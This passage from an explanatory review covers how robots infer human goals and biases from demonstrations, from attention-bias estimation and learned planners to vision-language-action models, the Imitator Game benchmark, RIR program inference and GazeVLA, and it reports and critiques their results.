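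The first test of the method used a grid world with parked cars, traffic cones and slippery ice. For each of 1,000 simulated drivers, the robot estimated three biases from 125 trips. It recovered the biases for ice and cones well, but the bias for parked cars less accurately. The penalty for hitting a parked car was so large that drivers attended to parked cars almost regardless of their bias, which left the robot little evidence to estimate it from.

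Banerjee and colleagues also checked whether inverse reinforcement learning could explain the same behaviour without a model of attention. A simulated driver with a tendency to ignore ice made 100 trips in one scene and drove over each of two ice patches about equally often. They then fitted a model of a fully attentive driver who might get extra reward from driving on ice, choose somewhat randomly or discount future rewards. The best-fitting model behaved more randomly than the original driver and sometimes failed to reach the goal. It drove over the first patch but largely avoided the second. The researchers chose the scene to show that such a failure is possible, so the test doesn't measure how common it is.

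A more realistic test used ten scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic. In each scene, one car had to yield, merge or change lanes among others that followed their recorded paths. A trained driving program controlled this car but could see only one other vehicle at a time, and its choice of vehicle depended on three biases, such as a preference for approaching vehicles. The method reliably recovered the biases of 215 versions of the program from 80 nine-second trips each, or about 12 minutes of driving. The estimates were worse with less data and hardly improved with more, up to 75 minutes.

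Twelve minutes is very little, but the robot started with the correct reward, a trained driving policy and the right list of biases. The simulated drivers also chose what to attend to exactly as the method assumes and never changed their choice during a trip, whereas real drivers shift their attention when something new appears. The test therefore shows that the calculation works in realistic traffic, but Banerjee and colleagues say they still have to validate it on human behaviour.

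A rough model of a bias may still be useful, since Chan and colleagues found that knowing only the type of bias, not its strength, often helped a robot considerably. They also suspect that learning how people are irrational is easier than making people act rationally.

### Learning how a person plans

Designers may not know which biases a person has. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the person's whole planner from data instead. They modelled the planner as a neural network that takes a map and a reward and outputs a policy. The robot trains the network to reproduce the person's actions, then keeps it fixed and searches for the reward under which the network best predicts the person's behaviour in a new task.

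Inferring both how a person plans and what they want requires the person to plan the same way across similar tasks. Even then, the robot could conclude that the person wants the opposite of their true goal and always picks the worst action. Shah and colleagues ruled this out in two ways. One version of their method learns how the person plans from tasks where the person's reward is known. The other starts with a network that imitates a perfect planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards together, so it tends to find explanations in which the person is nearly optimal.

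Known rewards would help in the drink scene. Suppose researchers paid people to avoid laptops and found that they overlooked half of them, and one of these people later took the long route on half of their unpaid trips. A robot that assumes people see every laptop would infer *w* = 0.5. A robot that has learned how often this person overlooks laptops would infer *w* = 1, because someone with that preference would make the detour on 88.1% of trips when they noticed the laptop and 11.9% when they didn't, which averages to 50%.

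Shah and colleagues tested both versions on simulated people in small grid worlds. Some of these people were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and others misjudged the risk of slipping. Half of them also chose somewhat randomly. The robot received 8,000 demonstrations, and in the first version it also received the rewards for 7,000 of them. They scored each inferred reward by the share of the maximum possible reward that a perfect planner would get by using it.

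| How the robot models planning | All simulated people | Perfectly rational person |
|---|---|---|
| Network that imitates a perfect planner | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Network that imitates a Boltzmann-rational planner | 79.7% | 73.9% |
| Network learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% |
| Network learned from a near-optimal starting point | 86.4% | 88.5% |
| Network learned without that starting point | 2.6% | 2.6% |
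| Exact calculation for a near-optimal planner | 71.9% | 98.1% |

Among the networks, learning the person's planner worked better on average than assuming one. But all the networks planned imperfectly. When the person was perfectly rational, even the network that imitated a perfect planner scored about 11 points less than the exact calculation. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning people's biases.

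Their detailed results support this conclusion for people who are biased but consistent. For all five biases, an exact calculation that assumed near-optimal planning gave a better reward than learning the planner. With an overconfident person, for instance, the exact calculation scored 97.5% and the two learned planners scored 82.1% and 86.7%. For a person who chose by the Boltzmann rule, however, the exact calculation scored only 8.7%, while both learned planners scored about 91%. The exact calculation probably assumed fewer random choices than the person made, and a designer might fix that more easily by estimating β than by learning the planner.

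The experiments used only simulated people, and few designers could collect thousands of demonstrations with known goals from a real person. Shah and colleagues suggested a middle ground between flexible learning and known biases. The later work on attention takes this approach by giving the robot a short list of possible biases and having it learn the strength of each.

### Adding a correction to goal-based predictions

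A robot can also keep its goal-based model and learn how the person departs from it. One simple version adds a term *g* to the Boltzmann formula:

P(*a* | *s*) ∝ exp(β × value of *a* + *g*(*s*, *a*))

With *g* = 0, this is the ordinary intent model. If *g* can take any form, the model can reproduce any policy a black-box model could. The designer therefore penalises large values of *g*, so that the robot relies on the goal when it has little data and on the recordings when it has more.

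Suppose the robot again believes that the person wants only the shortest route, with β = 4. The correction is a single number *c* added for the long route, with a penalty of *c*²/2. The person takes the long route every time. The robot predicts the long route with a probability of 43% after three trips, 71% after ten and 82% after twenty. A robot that only estimates β would still give the long route a probability of 50%.

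The correction improves the prediction without explaining the behaviour. It still favours the long route after someone moves the laptop there, as does the bonus for walking past the window. If laptops are on the robot's list, the penalty makes the robot attribute the detours to a dislike of laptops instead, which is wrong if the person acts out of habit.

The usual Boltzmann model treats each mistake as independent of earlier ones, so a person who has made the same mistake ten times is no more likely to make it again. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) instead applies the Boltzmann rule to complete policies. The robot initially assigns higher probabilities to policies with higher rewards, then updates these probabilities as it watches the person, and so learns which mistakes that person makes consistently.

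A simplified version for the drink scene has two policies, "usually short" and "usually long", each with a 10% chance that the person slips and takes the other route. If the robot assumes that the person cares only about distance, "usually long" starts with a probability of 11.9%. Each long trip multiplies the odds of that policy by 9, so after three its probability is 99.0%, and the robot predicts the long route next time with a probability of 89.2%. In another room, the robot would go back to predicting from the assumed goal unless its policies linked choices in the two rooms.

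Laidlaw and Dragan tested their method in *Overcooked*, a video game in which two players cook together. They report that it worked about as well for prediction and collaboration as models that imitate people, while using far less data. Jha and colleagues' program-writing method, ROTE, also assigns probabilities to complete patterns of behaviour, but it favours short programs over rewarding ones. Both teams tested their methods in games or simulations, not on robots that had to move safely among people.

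### Data needs and remaining errors

The remedies differ more in what the designer must know beforehand than in how long the robot has to watch.

| Remedy | Data about the person | What the designer must supply | Errors it can deal with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating β | A few actions | A short list of possible goals | Any error that makes the person's actions look unlikely, but it only reduces confidence |
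| Estimating a particular bias | About 12 minutes of simulated driving | The reward and a list of biases | Biases on the list |
| Learning the planner | Thousands of simulated demonstrations | Some known rewards, or the assumption that people are nearly optimal | Consistent planning errors that recur across tasks |
| Correcting goal-based predictions | Ten to twenty trips in the drink example | A goal-based model and a limit on the correction | Consistent departures from the model in familiar situations |

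These figures come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the remedies. A designer could also combine some of them. Estimating β takes so little computation that the robot can do it all the time. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a low value could prompt the robot to ask a question or switch to a more flexible model that needs more data.

A robot that estimates β will not notice an error if a wrong goal explains the person's actions well. Suppose someone who minds laptops (*w* = 1) never sees the laptop and takes the short route five times. The robot considers *w* = 0 or 1 and β = 4 or 0, with all four combinations equally likely at first. Someone who doesn't mind laptops (*w* = 0) would usually take the short route, so the probability of β = 4 rises from 50% to 89.5%. The robot becomes more confident in its model while learning the wrong preference. Adding a correction to the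 predictions does not help, because they are already accurate. A model of attention would include the possibility that the person overlooked the laptop, but if the reward is unknown, the five trips fit that explanation about as well as they fit indifference to laptops.

To tell the two apart, the robot needs evidence beyond the chosen routes. It could ask the person or record where they look. Banerjee and colleagues point to driving research that already models attention from gaze data and reaction times.

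## What current robot systems learn from human demonstrations

Robots in the earlier experiments mostly learned one task at a time. Laboratories now train single models on hundreds of hours of recordings covering many tasks. Most of these models copy the recorded actions, and they receive their goals mainly as words.

### How vision-language-action models learn

A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, starts as a vision-language model, a neural network that has learned from images and text to answer questions about pictures. As Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, explain, engineers then usually train it by behavioural cloning. Each example contains camera images *o*, an instruction *l* such as "put the mug on the rack", and the chunk of actions *a* that followed, typically recorded while a person operated the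 robot by remote control. The model learns the policy

π(*a* | *o*, *l*)

Some VLAs write movements as strings of symbols and predict them one at a time, as a language model does with words. Others use flow matching, which turns random noise into an action chunk. In training, the engineers blend a recorded action *a* with noise ε to get τ*a* + (1 − τ)ε, and the network learns to output the difference *a* − ε. If the recorded action is a movement of 10 cm, the noise is −2 cm and τ is 0.5, the network receives 4 cm and should output 12 cm. To act, the robot starts from pure noise and follows the network's output in a few small steps. Different noise can lead to different actions, so a robot trained on people who passed a chair on either side can pass it on one side instead of steering into it.

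World-action models, a newer family, start from a network that generates video. They learn to predict both how the scene will change and what the robot should do. *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists DreamZero, Fast-WAM and LingBot-VA as examples.

Neither kind of training requires the robot to work out why a person acted. The instruction states the goal, and some models break it into smaller goals. For example, π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, writes a short subtask and then predicts the actions for it. It learned this from recordings that people had labelled step by step.

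Pretraining may also provide some knowledge of what people want. A model that has learned from enough text and images may represent a drink next to a laptop as a hazard. But if every demonstration shows the same room, behaviour cloning does not train the model to use that knowledge when it chooses a route.

Engineers can add a later stage in which the robot practises and receives a reward for success. That reward is based on the designers' goal, and it gives no information about the demonstrators unless someone has inferred it from their behaviour. None of the experiments below includes such a stage.

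### A test with four levels of imitation

*The Imitator Game* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested how far robots can depart from a demonstrated movement and still do what the person was trying to do. The robot is given a video of a person doing a task and must do the same in its own scene, which differs from the person's at one of four levels. The table uses the paper's example of a person making tea with a tea bag.

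| Level | What differs | The robot's scene | What the robot can still reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing important | The same tea bag in the same place | The movement |
| L1 | Positions | The tea bag lies somewhere else | The final state of each object |
| L2 | Appearance or shape | Loose tea leaves | The task of making tea |
| L3 | Kind of object | Matcha powder, which needs mixing | The purpose |

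Moving the laptop in the drink scene is an L1 change. At L3, the robot must achieve a purpose even though the video never showed it the right movement, much like Meltzoff's infants, who completed acts they had only seen someone try and fail to do.

IG-10K, a dataset built for training, contains more than 20,000 pairs, each with a human video and a robot recording of the same task. The pairs cover over 50 tasks from homes, supermarkets, restaurants, logistics, hospitals and laboratories. About 11,700 use a real two-armed robot under remote control, and 10,000 use a simulated one. The same human video is used at all four levels, and only the robot's scene changes.

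Zhou and colleagues compared nine models in 15 variants:

- Four VLAs (OpenVLA, RDT-1B, GR00T-N1.6 and π0.5) receive a detailed written description of the human video.
- XSkill and UniSkill translate the video into skills that people and robots have in common.
- ACT, Diffusion Policy and VQ-BeT are cloned policies that receive a numerical summary of the video. The researchers combined each with three networks for summarising it, which gives nine variants.

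The networks that interpret the video or its description were frozen, and only the part that generates actions was trained. Freezing made the comparison feasible but reduced accuracy somewhat. It also kept the VLAs' language networks and the video encoders from adapting to the task of inferring a demonstration's purpose. In early runs without freezing, the language-based and video-based models improved by similar amounts, so freezing probably did not favour either kind.

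The researchers trained the models on 15, 30 or 45 tasks, then tested them on five of those tasks and five new ones, either directly ("zero-shot") or after fine-tuning with ten robot demonstrations per task. They also ran four of the models on a real robot, and volunteers judged videos of the attempts without knowing which model or level they were seeing.

### Where imitation gets harder

After fine-tuning on the new tasks, the four models tested on the real robot did about equally well from L0 to L2 and worse at L3.

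| Model | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| XSkill | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| ACT | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Diffusion Policy | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

*Share of attempts that human judges counted as full successes, averaged over the three amounts of pretraining.*

XSkill accounts for about two-thirds of the average drop between L2 and L3. Its successes fell from 42 in 75 attempts to 22, while ACT did not get worse. XSkill converts the human video into a sequence of learned skills, which may help when the same skills are enough for the task and mislead the robot when tea needs mixing instead of steeping. Average success on the five familiar tasks also fell at L3, from 0.54 to 0.39. XSkill lost only 0.06 on those tasks, while the other three methods lost about 0.18 on average.

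Zhou and colleagues conclude that using a different kind of object for the same purpose is the decisive barrier. It is less clear that the robots failed because they did not understand the purpose. π0.5 received a description that stated the purpose, but its success still fell from 0.37 to 0.28. A substitute object also has a different shape and weight and needs a different grip. Many of the recorded failures were mistimed grasps, in which the gripper closed too early or let go too soon. Some of the drop at L3 may therefore come from difficulty handling unfamiliar objects.

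The test was also made easier because the fine-tuned robots had apparently seen demonstrations with the same substitutes they faced in the test. Each task has only one substitution per level, and every level received the same amount of training data. A policy could therefore succeed at L3 by copying what the operator did with the matcha powder, without connecting it to the tea bag in the video. Using several substitutions per task, and keeping some out of training, would better test whether a policy makes that connection.

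The simulation did not reproduce the pattern. Across all 15 variants, success after fine-tuning was 0.58 at L0, 0.55 at L1, 0.37 at L2 and 0.54 at L3. The researchers attribute this to how they built the simulated scenes. The L2 scenes also changed which arm the robot had to use, and robots could often handle the L3 substitutes much like the original objects. The evidence for a barrier at L3 therefore comes from four models on one real robot.

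Without fine-tuning, the models mostly failed at new tasks. In simulation, the best variant reached 0.13, and the abstract's figure of below 13% for every model in this zero-shot test refers to these simulated results. On the real robot, human judges counted 29% of XSkill's attempts as successes, and π0.5, which had only the written description, succeeded in about 4% of its attempts. The judges' assessments of which simulated models did well closely matched the automatic score (a correlation of 0.86), although the judges could still have been more lenient overall.

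The drop at L3 also disappears in the zero-shot results from the real robot. After pretraining on 45 tasks, average success was 0.23 at L0 and 0.25 at L3. The robots may have been so unreliable at new tasks that the choice of object hardly mattered.

The researchers also tested whether the policies used the demonstration by showing them a video of an unrelated task. In simulation, Diffusion Policy's success rate on familiar tasks fell from 0.67 to zero. ACT's fell from 0.81 to 0.30, so it could sometimes recognise the task from the objects in front of it.

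### Whether more data would be enough

Zhou and colleagues doubt that more training data or a larger action-generating network will be enough for robots to learn to imitate intent. They recommend methods that treat a demonstration as evidence of its purpose, for instance by inferring the goal explicitly. However, more pretraining helped at every level in their real-robot results.

| Tasks in pretraining | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
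|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 30 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| 45 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.36 |

*Average success of the four models on new tasks after fine-tuning.*

With 45 tasks, the robots did slightly better at L3 than they had at L0 with 15 tasks, but the gap between L0 and L3 barely changed, from 0.11 to 0.12. These figures are consistent with the researchers' doubt but don't settle the question, because 45 tasks is a small collection and the frozen networks could not learn from it.

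Kareer and colleagues found stronger evidence that scale matters by varying how much robot data a model was trained on before it learned from people. They recorded people doing household tasks with cameras on their heads and sometimes on their wrists, and tracked their hand positions in three dimensions. The model learned to predict hand movements in the same way as the movements of a robot's gripper, with no special method for matching the two. It learned when to open and close the gripper from robot data alone.

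In each of four tests, the human recordings showed something missing from the robot's own demonstrations, such as an unfamiliar home or a new rule. The researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on equal parts human data and robot data from the most similar task.

| Test | Robot data only | Robot and human data |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack in a new home | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser in a new home | 25% | 50% |
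| Clearing a table with new objects | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs into cartons by colour | 57% | 78% |

Each test used only three to five hours of human recordings. These recordings helped only after the model had trained on robot data from sufficiently varied scenes, tasks and robots. Without this pretraining, the model represented human and robot recordings as two separate groups. As the pretraining data became more varied, the groups increasingly overlapped, which may be why the model could apply what it had learned from a hand to a gripper.

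This contradicts the general claim that scale doesn't help robots learn from people. It is weaker evidence that robots infer intent, because the human recordings showed the desired behaviour directly. A robot can learn which action to take in each situation, such as putting eggs of one colour in one carton, without inferring why anyone would sort them. The corresponding test at L3 might be to replace the cartons with bowls and see whether the robot still sorts the eggs by colour.

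Yuan and colleagues instead varied the amount of human data, from 1% to 100% of a collection of about 1,850 hours of recordings, while keeping the robot data and the number of training steps fixed. On recordings from a real robot, the error in predicting wrist movement fell by 20.2% for a VLA and 18.8% for a world-action model. Predictions of wrist rotation and finger positions did not consistently improve, perhaps because human hands differ from robot hands and are hard to track precisely.

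A hundredfold increase in human data also had only a modest effect on whole tasks. After further training on robot data in a simulated kitchen, the VLA's success rate rose from 38.3% to 43.8%, and the world-action model's from 39.6% to 45.4%. With 240 attempts per model, these gains amount to 13 and 14 extra successes, and either could be due to chance.

The content of the recordings mattered more. When Yuan and colleagues replaced a mixture of sources with about the same amount of data from a single source, wrist error was 2.8 to 5.7 times as large. Errors were also lower when clips showed complete actions with a recognisable goal, and when captions described the task in detail instead of giving one verb and one noun. A cloned policy can therefore benefit from information about goals, even if people have to supply it by cutting and labelling the recordings.

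### Inferring a program from a few demonstrations

Other systems do infer the goal. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) describes a method, RIR, that looks for a short program to explain one to three demonstrations. RIR's programs output goals, the order in which to achieve them, and constraints along the way, whereas the programs that Jha and colleagues' method, ROTE, uses to explain behaviour output actions. In one example, RIR's program finds all the utensils in the scene and requires the robot to put them in a pot upright, in order of size. A planner then works out the movements, so the same program can apply to different utensils on another table.

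A vision-language model proposes candidate programs after receiving the demonstrations. RIR weighs them with Bayes' rule, as inverse planning does with goals, and assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational. It applies this assumption twice, with a separate β for each: once to the choice of plan and once to the movements that carry it out. For each program, the planner checks that the demonstration achieves the program's goals and looks for other plans that would also have achieved them. It then samples many ways of carrying out each plan and summarises their costs in a single number:

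*F* = −(1/β) log(average of exp(−β × cost))

Failed attempts contribute zero to the average. Suppose β = 4 and every sampled way of carrying out plan A has a cost of 1. Plan B has a cost of 0.9 on one attempt in ten and fails on the rest. Then *F* is 1 for plan A and 1.48 for plan B. If β is also 4 for the choice of plan, a person would choose plan A with 87% probability. Comparing only the lowest-cost successful attempts would make plan B more likely, at 60%. The formula therefore expresses the assumption that people prefer plans that work reliably.

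Like the goal-inferring robot in the drink scene, RIR can learn from detours because it compares plans. It also favours specific explanations. Suppose only one in 50 efficient ways of putting a mug on a coaster keeps the mug upright. If the person keeps it upright, the demonstration is about 50 times as likely under a program that requires this as under one that doesn't. After three such demonstrations, the factor is about 125,000.

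After each round, the language model receives the scores and the reasons for failures, and proposes improved programs. RIR can only consider explanations that the model generates, so the model takes over much of the role of the designer who listed laptops in the drink scene. The designers still decide which physical relations a program can use, such as one object being on another.

In a two-dimensional simulation with 35 sorting and arranging tasks, Zandonati and colleagues compared RIR with the same language model without the planner's scores.

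| Tasks | Demonstrations | RIR | Without the planner's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 1 | 30.4% | 18.7% |
| Spatial | 3 | 58.9% | 22.4% |
| Spatial, with conditions or counting | 3 | 24.0% | 14.5% |

*Success in scenes that were not part of the demonstrations.*

On four long tasks with a real robot arm, RIR found the correct program for three, whether it had one demonstration or three. Its plans achieved the person's goal in 42% of new scenes after one demonstration and 57% after three. The version without the planner's scores achieved it in 10% after three. Some other versions did better than that, and the paper reports that RIR led its baselines by 34 percentage points after one demonstration and 28 after three.

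These figures count a plan as successful if it would have worked in a reconstruction of the scene, so they don't account for dropped objects. In practice, missed and dropped grasps were the main obstacle, because the robot did not correct its plan while carrying it out. The system can only pick up, move and place objects, so it could infer that someone wanted a hot drink but could not stir matcha into water.

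Zandonati and colleagues found that scoring explanations by their rationality helps a language model find the right goal. They did not compare RIR with a cloned policy or a VLA, so their results don't show that inferring goals works better than copying. The demonstrators also operated a robot by remote control, so there was no need to translate human hand movements into robot movements.

### Predicting where a person would look

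GazeVLA represents intent in a much simpler way, as the point in the image where a person would look. People usually look at an object before they reach for it, and where they look depends less on the shape of their hands than their movements do. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *GazeVLA*, therefore split the policy into two steps:

π(action, gaze | scene, instruction) = π(gaze | scene, instruction) × π(action | gaze, scene, instruction)

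The model first predicts a gaze point and then uses it to choose its movements. It learned this from 13 collections of first-person video with more than 150 million frames, some of which include recordings of where people looked. Fine-tuning then used a small number of human and robot demonstrations, and the robot demonstrations needed no gaze data.

GazeVLA uses gaze only to guide its next movement, and it is still a policy trained by behaviour cloning. A gaze point shows which object matters next but not why it matters, and GazeVLA does not use gaze to distinguish a demonstrator's preferences from oversights.

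On six simulated tasks, GazeVLA succeeded in 49% of attempts on average. LFA, another method that uses human gaze, reached 43%, π0.5 reached 41%, and HRDT, which also learns from human data, reached 39%. With distracting objects in the scene, GazeVLA scored 28% and π0.5 22%. With different lighting, the scores were 27% and 23%.

On six tasks with real robots, GazeVLA's success rate was 12.1 percentage points higher than that of π0.5. But GazeVLA had been fine-tuned on both human and robot demonstrations, and π0.5 only on robot demonstrations. For typing on a keyboard, for example, GazeVLA had 100 human demonstrations in addition to the 20 from the robot. Li and colleagues explain that the original version of π0.5 does not support this kind of joint training, although Kareer and colleagues had added it. The 12.1-point difference therefore combines the effect of gaze with the effect of the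 extra data.

A test that removed one part of the system at a time separates these effects better. The robot had to pick up and place fruit, and its own demonstrations showed only strawberries in a small area.

| Version | Familiar setting | New positions | New objects | New background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 19/20 | 6/10 | 8/10 | 6/10 |
| Without predicting gaze | 16/20 | 5/10 | 6/10 | 5/10 |
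| Without human data in fine-tuning | 17/20 | 3/10 | 5/10 | 2/10 |
| Without human data in pretraining | 13/20 | 1/10 | 2/10 | 0/10 |

Predicting gaze raised the total from 32 to 39 successes in 50 attempts, a difference that could be due to chance. Leaving human data out of pretraining reduced the total to 16. Most of the system's ability to handle new situations therefore came from the human recordings.

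The robot relies on the predicted gaze point. When the researchers moved the point to a different piece of fruit, the robot picked up that piece instead. In a task that required collecting several fruits, it succeeded in 65% of attempts, whether it used its own predictions or real human gaze. It succeeded in 50% with points chosen by a general vision-language model, 40% with no gaze point, and 25% with random points. Comparing these results with the 40% may exaggerate the benefit of gaze, because the researchers switched off the gaze input in a model that had learned to depend on it.

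People could also record demonstrations faster with their own hands, making about 100 in ten minutes, compared with about 20 by operating the robot. A robot trained to move bottles on ten minutes of robot data succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts when the researchers added either ten minutes of human data or another 20 minutes of robot data. To make the human recordings more useful, the researchers asked people to move like a robot and look at the objects that mattered for the task. Recordings of people behaving naturally might help less.
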